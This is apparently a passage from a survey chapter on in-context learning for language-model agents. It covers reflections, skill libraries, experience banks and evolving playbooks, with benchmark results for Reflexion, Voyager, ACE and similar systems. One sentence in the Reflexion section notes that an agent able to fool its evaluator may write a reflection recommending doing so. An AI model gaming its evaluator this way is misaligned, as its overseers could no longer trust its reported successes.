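Shinn and colleagues describe a reflection as a "semantic" gradient signal. Like a gradient, a reflection gives a direction of change, but for the context instead of the weights. A score of 0 shows only that the attempt failed, whereas a reflection contains a suggested change, such as going to desk 1 first.

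A gradient comes with a guarantee that a reflection lacks. If *J*(θ) is the expected reward and *g* is its exact gradient, a small step of size α gives

$$J(\theta + \alpha g) \approx J(\theta) + \alpha \lVert g \rVert^2$$

which is an improvement whenever *g* is not zero and α is small enough. A policy-gradient estimate of *g* is noisy but right on average. Nothing ensures this for a reflection, which is a guess based on one failure, perhaps with a few earlier guesses to hand. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee of success.

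Reflections also have no equivalent of the step size α, which scales how much each update changes the policy. Adding one sentence may leave the policy unchanged or overturn it completely.

A single failure can also have many explanations. Suppose the WebShop agent buys sneakers and learns only that it failed. It may have missed any combination of the four requirements (waterproof, soft sole, colour and price), which leaves 15 possibilities. A reward of 0.75 for the right kind of product narrows these to four. The agent can check the colour and the price on the page, but the shop hides the other two attributes, so the reflection may have to guess between them. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) makes the general point that one outcome does not identify which assumption was mistaken or which decision mattered.

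*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether written feedback works like a gradient in programs that rewrite a model's instructions after reading its mistakes. If it does, feedback based on a false answer key should make the instructions worse. On three reasoning benchmarks, false keys caused no significant drop in accuracy, although the tests could have missed a small one. Melcer and colleagues think most useful changes were general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which helps whatever the correct answers are. Reflections on a single ALFWorld room are more specific, so this result may not apply to them.

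### Signals, resets and diagnoses

Reflexion needs a reliable success signal, because the evaluator determines when the agent stops and what it tries to fix. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of a single GPT-4 sample. Programs that passed all of the agent's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent submitted many faulty programs too early. On the Rust problems, reflecting without tests lowered the success rate from 60% to 52%, apparently because the agent kept editing programs that already worked. If an agent can fool its evaluator, it may even write a reflection that recommends doing so.

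The method also depends on restarting the same task. In another house, a note that the lamp is on desk 1 would probably send the agent to the wrong place.

Reflection helps only if the model can work out why it failed. StarChat-beta, a small model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of ALFWorld runs with GPT-3.5 and found that in 16 of the 50 tasks that needed reflections, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections from these 16 tasks named the object that the task was about.

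In one of these tasks, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct instruction appeared at the start of every attempt. The reflection writer reads its earlier reflections, so it can copy a mistake from one to the next.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, whereas with its reflections it had needed 7 and 8 attempts. It did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts. Two tasks are weak evidence that the reflections did harm, especially because the paper is inconsistent about how many of the 16 the original agent eventually solved.

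Giving the reflection writer better evidence improved its reflections more than the agent's performance. When a program picked out the failed actions and put them in the writer's prompt, 86% of reflections named the right object, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. With the newer GPT-4o mini, every reflection named the right object even without this aid, and the agent solved two. Many of these tasks were evidently too hard for the agent, regardless of what the reflections contained.

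Stronger models also have trouble finding the cause of a failure. For *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labeled the most important errors in 1,821 recorded episodes from six environments. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether anything had gone wrong, at which steps, and why. Both models correctly judged whether anything had gone wrong about 94% of the time, but each answered all three questions correctly on fewer than 30% of the episodes.

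The benchmark also tests whether agents avoid a similar error later. For errors confined to a single step, they did so 48.5% of the time when the model's reflection had been fully correct and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Finding the right step did not help by itself, since Huang and colleagues' figures imply that agents avoided the error only about 21% of the time when the model had found the step but misjudged the cause. These are correlations, and some errors may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid.

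The writer may also miss the same errors the actor missed. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that has accepted a plausible but false result from a tool will rarely question it later. Its method instead compares successful and failed transcripts of the same task from nine models, turns the differences into recovery rules, and trains an agent to recover from errors within an episode.

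People can be better than language models at learning from failed attempts. In one case from *TEC* (2026), a collection of human problem-solving attempts, someone answered a question wrongly, realised they had misread it, and got it right on the second attempt. A plain language model failed the same question five times. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* that people playing repeated games changed their strategies fairly steadily, while the gains of self-improving agents were often noisy and short-lived.

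### Revising an answer within one episode

In Madaan, Tandon and colleagues' *Self-Refine* (2023), a model also criticises its own work, but within a single episode. It drafts an answer, then goes through up to four rounds of feedback and revision, with no reset and no outside signal of whether the draft was right.

Reflecting on a failed attempt works when the model can see the fault by rereading. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, since a missing concept is easy to spot. In mathematics its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT, tested on the same problems, found nothing wrong with 94% of its answers. Madaan and colleagues report that the gain in mathematics rose to 5% or more when an external source identified the wrong answers.

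*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revision without new information behaves much like generating the answer again. A failed attempt in ALFWorld provides new information because the environment responds to every action. Reflexion's programming experiments fall between these two cases because the agent revises one function and submits it once, as in Self-Refine, but also runs the program and sees which tests fail.

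### Training the reflection writer

Like LaMer, *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) rewards a reflection when the next attempt succeeds, but it rewards only the words of the reflection, so the model learns to reflect in general and not just to solve that task. Both methods train the model for a second attempt at the same task.

In many situations an agent can't retry the same task. A chess opponent will not replay the same moves, and a cook can't get spoiled ingredients back. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, ICML 2026) therefore introduces the In-context Training task, where lessons have to work on new tasks of the same type. An actor attempts three or five tasks, once each. A second model, the *reflector*, reads the transcripts and the actor's current instructions, then writes new instructions for the next batch. This repeats for ten rounds.

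Both models start as Qwen2.5-7B, and only the reflector is trained. For each training example it writes eight candidate instructions *s*, and the actor replays the previous batch of *k* tasks under each. The reward is the average result:

$$R(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R(\text{actor}, \text{task}_j, s)$$

Replaying old tasks could reward instructions that fit only those tasks, so the prompt asks the reflector to write for future ones. Shalev and colleagues tested the reflector on task types it had not seen in training, so that it could not rely on memorised instructions. The table gives success rates in percent for two task types from ALFWorld and four from MiniHack, a collection of small grid worlds.

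| Task type | Initial instructions | Untrained, 3 episodes | Trained, 3 episodes | Untrained, 5 episodes | Trained, 5 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and place an object | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Place two objects | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
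| Zap an item | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

Training the reflector helped in every case except the zapping task with three episodes. That task was the hardest, and a batch of three episodes may contain no successes to learn from. Some of the smaller gains could be noise, since results varied by several points between runs. The improvement over the initial instructions is also somewhat inflated, because each reflector was scored on its best instructions from ten rounds, which were chosen using the same tasks. Trained and untrained reflectors both had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

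Transfer to a different benchmark was less reliable. Reflectors trained on MiniHack with three episodes did worse than the untrained model on all six ALFWorld task types. With five episodes, training helped on four types but not on placing one object or cooling and placing an object. The untrained model generally did better with three episodes than with five, and compared with its three-episode results, five-episode training showed clear gains only on examining an object under a lamp and heating an object.

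Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, train the acting and the reflecting together in one model. After each episode, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. The estimate earns the actor extra reward for progress beyond its previous success rate on the task. The lesson goes into a store for use on similar tasks. In the version with trained reflection, the reward for the whole reflection is

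$$R_{\text{reflect}} = R_{\text{task}} \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{predicted outcome} = \text{actual outcome}\}$$

where the second factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike in LaMer, it makes no difference to this reward whether the lesson helps later. If a failed episode earns 0, correctly predicting the failure earns nothing either.

The other version uses untrained reflections, but it tells the model whether the episode succeeded and shows it an earlier transcript with the opposite outcome. The table compares success rates in percent.

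| Environment | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained reflection | Qwen2.5-7B, trained reflection | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained reflection | Llama 3.1 8B, trained reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.7 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 91.4 |
| WebShop | 78.9 | 82.3 | 71.9 | 80.5 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 38.3 | 39.1 | 24.5 |
| MineSweeper | 47.9 | 48.2 | 52.3 | 59.9 |

Training the model to reflect made almost no difference on MineSweeper with Qwen. With Llama, it lowered results on ALFWorld and, by a wide margin, on Sokoban. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

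A cleaner test on WebShop varied only the weight of the reflection reward. Success rose from 75.8% without the reward to 82.3% at full weight. When the trained writer could also compare two transcripts, it predicted outcomes most accurately, but the agent's success rate fell to 77.1%.

Most of RetroAgent's gain over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from changes to the model's weights during training, not from its stored lessons. On WebShop, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on 66.9% of tasks at the first attempt. The version of RetroAgent with trained reflection succeeded on 77.1% without the stored lessons and 82.3% with them. Within three attempts, it reached 99.0% with or without the lessons.

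## Skill libraries reused across tasks

A *skill library* stores procedures, often as program code, that can apply to many different tasks, whereas a reflection covers one failed attempt. The agent may attempt each task only once, so any benefit must come from earlier, different tasks.

### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early and influential example for the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials to craft better and better tools. The agent acts through JavaScript programs written by a frozen GPT-4. It has five working parts:

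1. *Task proposer.* GPT-4 reads the agent's inventory, surroundings and lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposes the next task, with instructions to discover as many diverse things as possible but to avoid tasks that are still too hard.
2. *Code loop.* GPT-4 writes a program and the game runs it. GPT-4 then repairs the program using error reports and game messages, such as one that a stick requires two more planks. After four rounds without success, the agent asks for another task.
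3. *Check.* A second GPT-4 instance judges whether the agent has completed the task. Only programs that pass enter the library.
4. *Index.* GPT-3.5 describes the program in words, and an embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
5. *Retrieval and combination.* For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan. The five programs whose descriptions best match the plan and the current situation go into GPT-4's prompt, and the new program can call them.

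In 160 rounds of code-writing, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. The table compares Voyager with a version that had no library, giving the average number of rounds in successful runs, with the number of successes out of three in brackets. For the last four tasks, the agent started with an empty inventory in a new world but kept its library.

| Goal | With library | Without library |
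|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3) | 7 (3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3) | 9 (3) |
| Iron tool | 21 (3) | 29 (3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1) | – (0) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) |
| New world: compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) |

The library made little difference to the first two tools, when it contained almost nothing to build on. It helped more with later tools and in the new world, although there were only three runs per goal. Voyager made a wooden tool 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT. Du credits the library with this difference, but AutoGPT also lacked the task proposer and the check. When Wang and colleagues gave AutoGPT Voyager's library in the new world, it succeeded in 4 of 12 runs, compared with none without the library.

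### What a program can hold

Each time a model reads a written lesson, it has to turn the lesson into actions and can make a new mistake. A stored program runs the same instructions on every call. The agent can test it before storing it, and one program can call another. Suppose a task has five parts and the model writes each part correctly 90% of the time. The whole program works 59% of the time if the model writes all five parts from scratch, and 90% of the time if four working parts are already in the library.

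Sharing skills also spreads defects, because a faulty skill breaks every program that relies on it. Without its self-verification check, Voyager found 73% fewer items. The check still made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

A stored program also cannot respond to a situation its writer did not foresee. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of booking a flight. The program types "New York" and moves on to the next field, but the website opens a list of nearby airports and waits for a choice. An agent that follows written steps can look at the list and pick an airport.

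The main system in "Agent Workflow Memory" stores routines, called workflows, for the agent to read. A workflow has a description and a series of steps, each with the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. Placeholders replace specific details, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system extracts workflows only from attempts judged successful. An agent that had learned to find a place on a map later extended that workflow to look up the place's zip code.

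With these workflows, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of WebArena's 812 tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written help for these websites completed 23.5%, or 15.0% when it received pages in the same format as the new system. Many WebArena tasks are variations on a template, which makes workflows easy to reuse. On a subset with only one task per template, GPT-4 completed 33.2% with workflows and the same-format earlier agent completed 20.5%, so the workflows also helped with tasks from different templates.

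Testing skills may matter more than whether they are written as code or text. On web tasks in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), an agent succeeded 32.6% of the time with untested text skills, 39.0% with tested programs rewritten as text, and 40.1% when it could run the programs directly. The first two conditions also differ in how the system derived the skills, so testing may not account for the whole 6.4-point difference between them.

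In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) had an agent learn skills before it was given the tasks. The agent explored a website for 160 rounds, proposing skills, practising them and turning successful attempts into Python functions, which it then tested with sample inputs. On WebArena, these functions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. The weaker GPT-4o mini, using functions that GPT-4o had written, improved from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks from four live websites, GPT-4o's rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%.

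An agent can overlook a working function or call it with the wrong input. On a recipe site, the agent overlooked a search function that would have found a hamburger recipe. In another task, it chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

### Skill files

Many current agents load skills from folders of ordinary files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format in October, and the company made it an open standard that December. Each folder contains a SKILL.md file with a name, a short description and instructions, and can include scripts and reference documents. The agent initially sees only the names and descriptions (Anthropic, *Building agents with Skills*). It opens the rest when a skill seems relevant, which saves space in the context. Willison (2025) noted that the standard's website listed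 Cursor and VS Code among its adopters, and that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent Codex.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million such skills across public and partner collections. About 60% of the 767,430 they could download consisted of a single file, so most skills are closer to Agent Workflow Memory's written routines than to Voyager's programs.

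### Skills written by models and by people

SkillsBench measures how much skills help on 87 professional tasks with automatic tests. People contributed the skills, which had to cover a class of problems without revealing the answer to any test task. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On a flood-risk task, the rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% because the skill named the statistical method that US hydrologists use and showed how to apply it.

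Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, each agent read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. The agent then attempted the task with those skills in a new session. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
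| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did worse with self-written skills than with no skills, but bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills. On one Claude Code task, writing the skills used up the run before the second session had produced an answer. Some advice was wrong but stated confidently. For example, one skill included a length conversion that made the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark later accepted that reading of the units too. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), agents scored only 1.3 points lower with self-written skills than with none.

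This experiment also leaves out most of how Voyager learned. The model writes its skills before it has tried the task, so they contain no lessons from success or failure. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agent uses them immediately on the same task, so the experiment does not test reuse.

Models do much better when they can revise their skills. On SkillsBench, *Skill∞* (2026) reports 60.7% for skills a model optimised repeatedly, 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the model wrote without this process. The comparison with human-written skills favours the model, because its optimised skills were specific to each task, while the human contributors had to write for a whole class of problems.

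*SkillFlow* (2026) tests reuse more directly, with 166 tasks in 20 families that each share a workflow. The agent starts each family with an empty library, solves the tasks in order and revises its skills after each one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.65% to 71.08%. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, reports that Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.6 points on the same benchmark despite using skills in about two thirds of cases, and that GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6 points. Some current models can therefore write useful skills from experience, but frequent use of a library is poor evidence that it helps.

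### What goes wrong as a library grows

The most common retrieval failure in recent tests is that the agent opens no skill. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) added irrelevant skills to a library that contained the right ones. With 1,000 additions, the share of runs in which the agent opened no skill rose from 9.2% to 50.8%. When agents did open skills, they mostly chose correctly. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern in much smaller libraries, where most of the effect appeared between one skill and ten, with little further change up to thirty. Voyager avoids this failure because it always puts five skills in the prompt, but they may be the wrong ones.

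*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that selection accuracy held steady until the skill library reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. Similarity between skills played a central part, because similar skills are harder to tell apart. An agent that saves a new skill after every success will tend to produce near-duplicates. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o built a large collection of narrow skills and rarely used them, while GPT-5.3-Codex kept fewer skills and used them more often.

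Merging skills can also cause problems. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words after repeated edits, including repairs for individual cells in old spreadsheets. Each edit recorded a real failure, but few future tasks would involve those cells. In SkillsBench, the longest skills raised success by 0.7 points and the shortest by 19, though only five tasks had skills in the longest group.

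Because a skill runs the same way each time, it can also stop working when a website moves a button or a software package changes its commands, even if nobody has edited the skill. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind each skill, such as the address of a web service, and checking them regularly. When the system identified the broken assumption, a model repaired the skill in one round 78% of the time, compared with 10% when the model had to find the problem itself.

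Regular maintenance seems to help with all of these problems. In *SkillOps* (2026), a system that removes damaged and redundant skills still solved 80.5% of tasks with a library of 2,000 skills, more than 31 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. The proportion of degraded skills rose from 15% to 90% as the library grew, so the test does not separate the effect of size from that of poor quality.

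### A career of tasks

With a skill library, the unit of learning is a career of different tasks instead of repeated attempts at one. If *L*ᵢ is the library before task *x*ᵢ and *p* is the chance of success, the average benefit over *N* tasks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(x_i, L_i) - p(x_i, \varnothing)\big]$$

where ∅ stands for an empty library. The second term takes the place of memory-free retry. A success rate that rises during the career is weak evidence without it, because the later tasks may simply be easier.

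Reuse across tasks changes what is worth storing. A general skill may help less often than a fact about one room, but over a much longer period. Suppose a skill saves eight rounds of work on one task in twenty, an average of 0.4 rounds per task. If its presence also makes the agent overlook other skills, adding an average of 0.5 rounds per task, the agent is better off without it, no matter how many tasks it does. The same calculation applies to stores of general lessons, which hold advice instead of procedures.

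The order of tasks also matters, since early skills become parts of later ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced Voyager's task proposer with a random sequence of tasks, the agent found 93% fewer items. Gains may also come early. On WebArena's map site, Agent Workflow Memory improved quickly over the first 40 or so tasks and then levelled off.

Voyager's prompt tells GPT-4 to write generic functions because later programs will reuse them. No reward reinforces this, so Voyager carries skills over and improves across tasks without assigning credit across episodes. Li's survey describes two newer systems that do assign this credit. SkillGen selects skills by counting the failures they repair and the new failures they cause. SkillMaster trains a model to edit skills and rewards each edit for the difference it makes to performance.

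## Experience banks and evolving playbooks

Besides procedures, an agent can carry general lessons from task to task, such as "check the colour before buying". Most systems that collect such lessons use one of two designs. An *experience bank* holds many entries, and the agent retrieves a few of them for each new task. A *playbook* is a single document that a model edits after each task and reads in full before the next.

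An experience bank can grow without lengthening the context, but a search of it can miss a good lesson. A playbook needs no search, but the model has to read every lesson each time, and one bad edit can damage the whole document.

### Retrieving lessons from similar tasks

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early combination of the two designs. Its agent first practises on training tasks, retrying failed ones with Reflexion, and saves every transcript. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes at different tasks, and keeps a list of general rules. It can add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. A new rule starts with a count of 2, which rises by 1 with each edit or upvote and falls by 1 with each downvote. The rule is deleted when its count reaches 0. GPT-4 votes after reading more transcripts, not after seeing the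 rule in use, so the count reflects agreement more than usefulness.

In the test, an agent built on GPT-3.5 gets one attempt at each new task. Its context contains the whole list of rules and the successful transcripts from the most similar practice tasks. One rule advised it to consider what an item is normally used for, and the agent began looking for a pan on the stove instead of in the drawers. The table gives success rates in percent.

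| What the agent has from practice | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 40 |
| Rules | 36 | 50 |
| Similar transcripts | 31 | 55 |
| Both | 39 | 59 |

Reflexion reached 40% and 54% after three retries of the test tasks, so practice on other tasks helped about as much as those retries. Retrieving the right examples mattered, since the ALFWorld success rate was 42.5% with randomly chosen transcripts. Deriving the rules partly from the agent's reflections lowered the HotPotQA result to 29%, possibly because some reflections were false.

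ExpeL learned from practice tasks whose outcomes it knew. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, removed both the practice phase and the known outcomes. Tasks arrive one at a time, and for each the agent goes through five steps:

1. It finds the most similar past task by comparing embeddings of the task descriptions, and puts the lessons from that task into its instructions.
2. It attempts the new task once.
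3. The same model reads the transcript and judges whether the attempt succeeded.
4. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a success they explain what worked, and after a failure they explain how to avoid the mistake.
5. The lessons go into the bank, which never merges or deletes entries.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on WebArena without its map site and on SWE-Bench-Verified, where the agent has to fix reported problems in software projects. The table gives success rates in percent.

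| Model | WebArena, no memory | WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | SWE-Bench, no memory | SWE-Bench, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 | – | – |

The lessons also reduced the number of steps Gemini 2.5 Flash needed per WebArena task from 9.7 to 8.3, and most of the reduction came on tasks it solved. On Mind2Web, a web benchmark that counts a task as solved only if every step is correct, ReasoningBank helped a little, but success rates stayed below 6%.

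On WebArena's shopping site, lessons from successes alone raised Flash's success rate from 39.0% to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%, or about six more tasks. Agent Workflow Memory, whose workflows describe what to do and have no obvious place for a warning, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also learned from failures.

The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time on this site. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the results hardly changed, although a perfect judge did best. As with Melcer and colleagues' false answer keys, much of the benefit may come from general advice that is sound even when the judgment is wrong.

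### Rewriting a playbook and editing it

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a single document to maintain while it works through a series of questions. The model has two roles. As the *generator* it answers question *x* with the help of the current cheatsheet *M*, and as the *curator* it writes the next version:

$$y_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, y_i)$$

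The curator has no access to the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the solution is worth keeping. In a second version, the system retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, and the curator updates the cheatsheet before the generator answers.

With this second version, GPT-4o's success rate in the Game of 24 rose from 10% to 99%. It reached only 19% with the same instructions and an empty cheatsheet, so the stored material accounted for most of the gain. Early in the series, the model had written a Python program that tries every combination of the four numbers, and it reused this program for nearly every later puzzle. The cheatsheet therefore worked more like a skill library with one excellent skill than a collection of advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics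 competition, however, the first version of the method raised its score from 23% to 50% (from 7 to 15 of the 30 questions). Smaller models gained little because they produced few correct solutions to store.

A curator that rewrites the whole document puts every old lesson at risk each time. If a detail has a 98% chance of surviving one rewrite, its chance of surviving 60 is

$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$$

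The loss can also happen in a single rewrite. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60 the cheatsheet had 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no cheatsheet. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*.

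Their own system, ACE, divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model, and leaves the merging to an ordinary program:

1. The generator attempts the task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it.
2. The *reflector* studies the transcript and works out lessons, in up to five rounds.
3. The curator writes only the new entries.
4. The program adds them to the playbook and merges entries with nearly the same meaning.

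Each entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it harmed. Unlike ExpeL's votes, these counters reflect what happened when the agent had the entry in its context. Old entries keep their wording unless an edit targets them.

Most of ACE's benefit comes from the small edits. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the average of two success measures was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when the curator rewrote the whole playbook and 70.3% when it made small edits. The separate reflector contributed less, raising the average from 55.1% to 56.8% in a comparison that also included AppWorld's harder tasks.

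### Learning with and without correct answers

ACE can build its playbook on training tasks before the test or update it after each answer during the test. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods with the frozen model DeepSeek-V3.1, on AppWorld and on two financial tasks. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Method | When it learns | Correct answers available | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
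| No adaptation | – | – | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | Yes | – | 71.8 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| ACE | During the test | Yes | – | 76.6 |
| ACE | During the test | No | 59.5 | 72.9 |

Access to correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where faulty code produces an error message that the reflector can learn from. The financial tasks provide less feedback of this kind, and Dynamic Cheatsheet without answers did worse on them than no adaptation. When ACE learned during the test without answers, its average score rose even though it did worse on one task. It improved from 67.5% to 78.5% on financial calculations but fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on labelling items in company reports with one of 139 types. A model that picks the wrong label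 gets no sign of its mistake and may store it as a lesson.

The AppWorld comparison is not quite even, because ACE scored 59.5% after starting with a playbook built on training tasks. Starting with an empty playbook, it scored 56.1%, still ahead of Dynamic Cheatsheet.

Occasional bad lessons lowered ACE's score only slightly. On the labelling task, ACE scored 78.3% when it learned beforehand with correct answers. It scored 76.1% when Zhang and colleagues made the reflector deliberately harmful at every fifth step. When they made it harmful at every step, ACE scored 66.7%, which was worse than having no playbook.

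A long playbook also makes the input longer. On AppWorld, ACE more than doubled the input per task, from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. Most of this text is the same at every step, so its computations can be stored and reused. In a test with GPT-5.1, stored computations covered 92% of the input and reduced its price by 83%. Building the playbook took 39 million input tokens, compared with 204 million for GEPA, an optimizer that searches over whole prompts. ACE's figure is for a single pass through the training tasks, whereas the accuracy results allowed up to five. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also evolves the instructions an agent follows to build its context, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

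### A lesson list in place of a weight update

ACE usually learns from one attempt at a time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method for language models, instead compares several attempts at the same question. It uses the group's average reward as the baseline and divides by the standard deviation to get each attempt's score, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

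The four sneaker purchases with rewards 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 would have advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Yuzheng Cai, Siqi Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's comparison between attempts in a group but replaces the numerical advantage with text. A frozen model summarises each attempt, explains why some did better than others and records the difference as a short lesson. In the sneakers example, the lesson might be that the successful attempt selected the colour before buying. The model then uses the lessons from the whole batch to add, delete or modify entries in a list, which goes into the context for the next round of attempts. If every attempt in a group earned the same reward, the system writes no lesson, just as GRPO would give each attempt an advantage of zero.

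Learning used 100 mathematics problems with known answers. Each problem was attempted five times in each of three passes, for 1,500 attempts in all. The table compares the results with those of ReTool, which trains a model's weights. All the models could run code. The scores are average success rates, in percent, over 32 runs.

| Model | Method | Approximate cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
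| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | No learning | – | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Lesson list | $18 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | No learning | – | 29.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lesson list | $4 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No learning | – | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (ReTool) | $10,000 | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The two smaller models give a fairer comparison of lessons with weight training, because they started at similar levels. The lesson list added 4 to 6 points, and weight training added 26 to 37. Cai and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which $18 worth of lessons beat $10,000 worth of training. But the DeepSeek model that received those lessons has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the trained one, and was already ahead before it had any lessons. Lessons are therefore a cheap way to improve a model that is too large or too closed to train,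 but they are not a substitute for weight training.

The gain also depended on comparing several attempts and having the correct answers. With only one attempt per problem, the DeepSeek model scored 80.4% and 69.3% on the two competitions. With five attempts but without access to the correct answers, it scored 80.7% and 68.9%. Lessons it wrote without attempting any problems did not help. Comparing attempts also improved ReasoningBank. When Ouyang and colleagues had the agent attempt each WebArena task five times and draw lessons from the differences, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 48.8% to 51.8%.

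Using the large model with its lessons saves on training but costs more per problem. Cai and colleagues estimate that each answer costs 2 cents, compared with half a cent for the trained model on fully used hardware. At those prices, the trained model would recover its extra training cost after about 665,000 problems.

### Testing lessons and tracing them to their source

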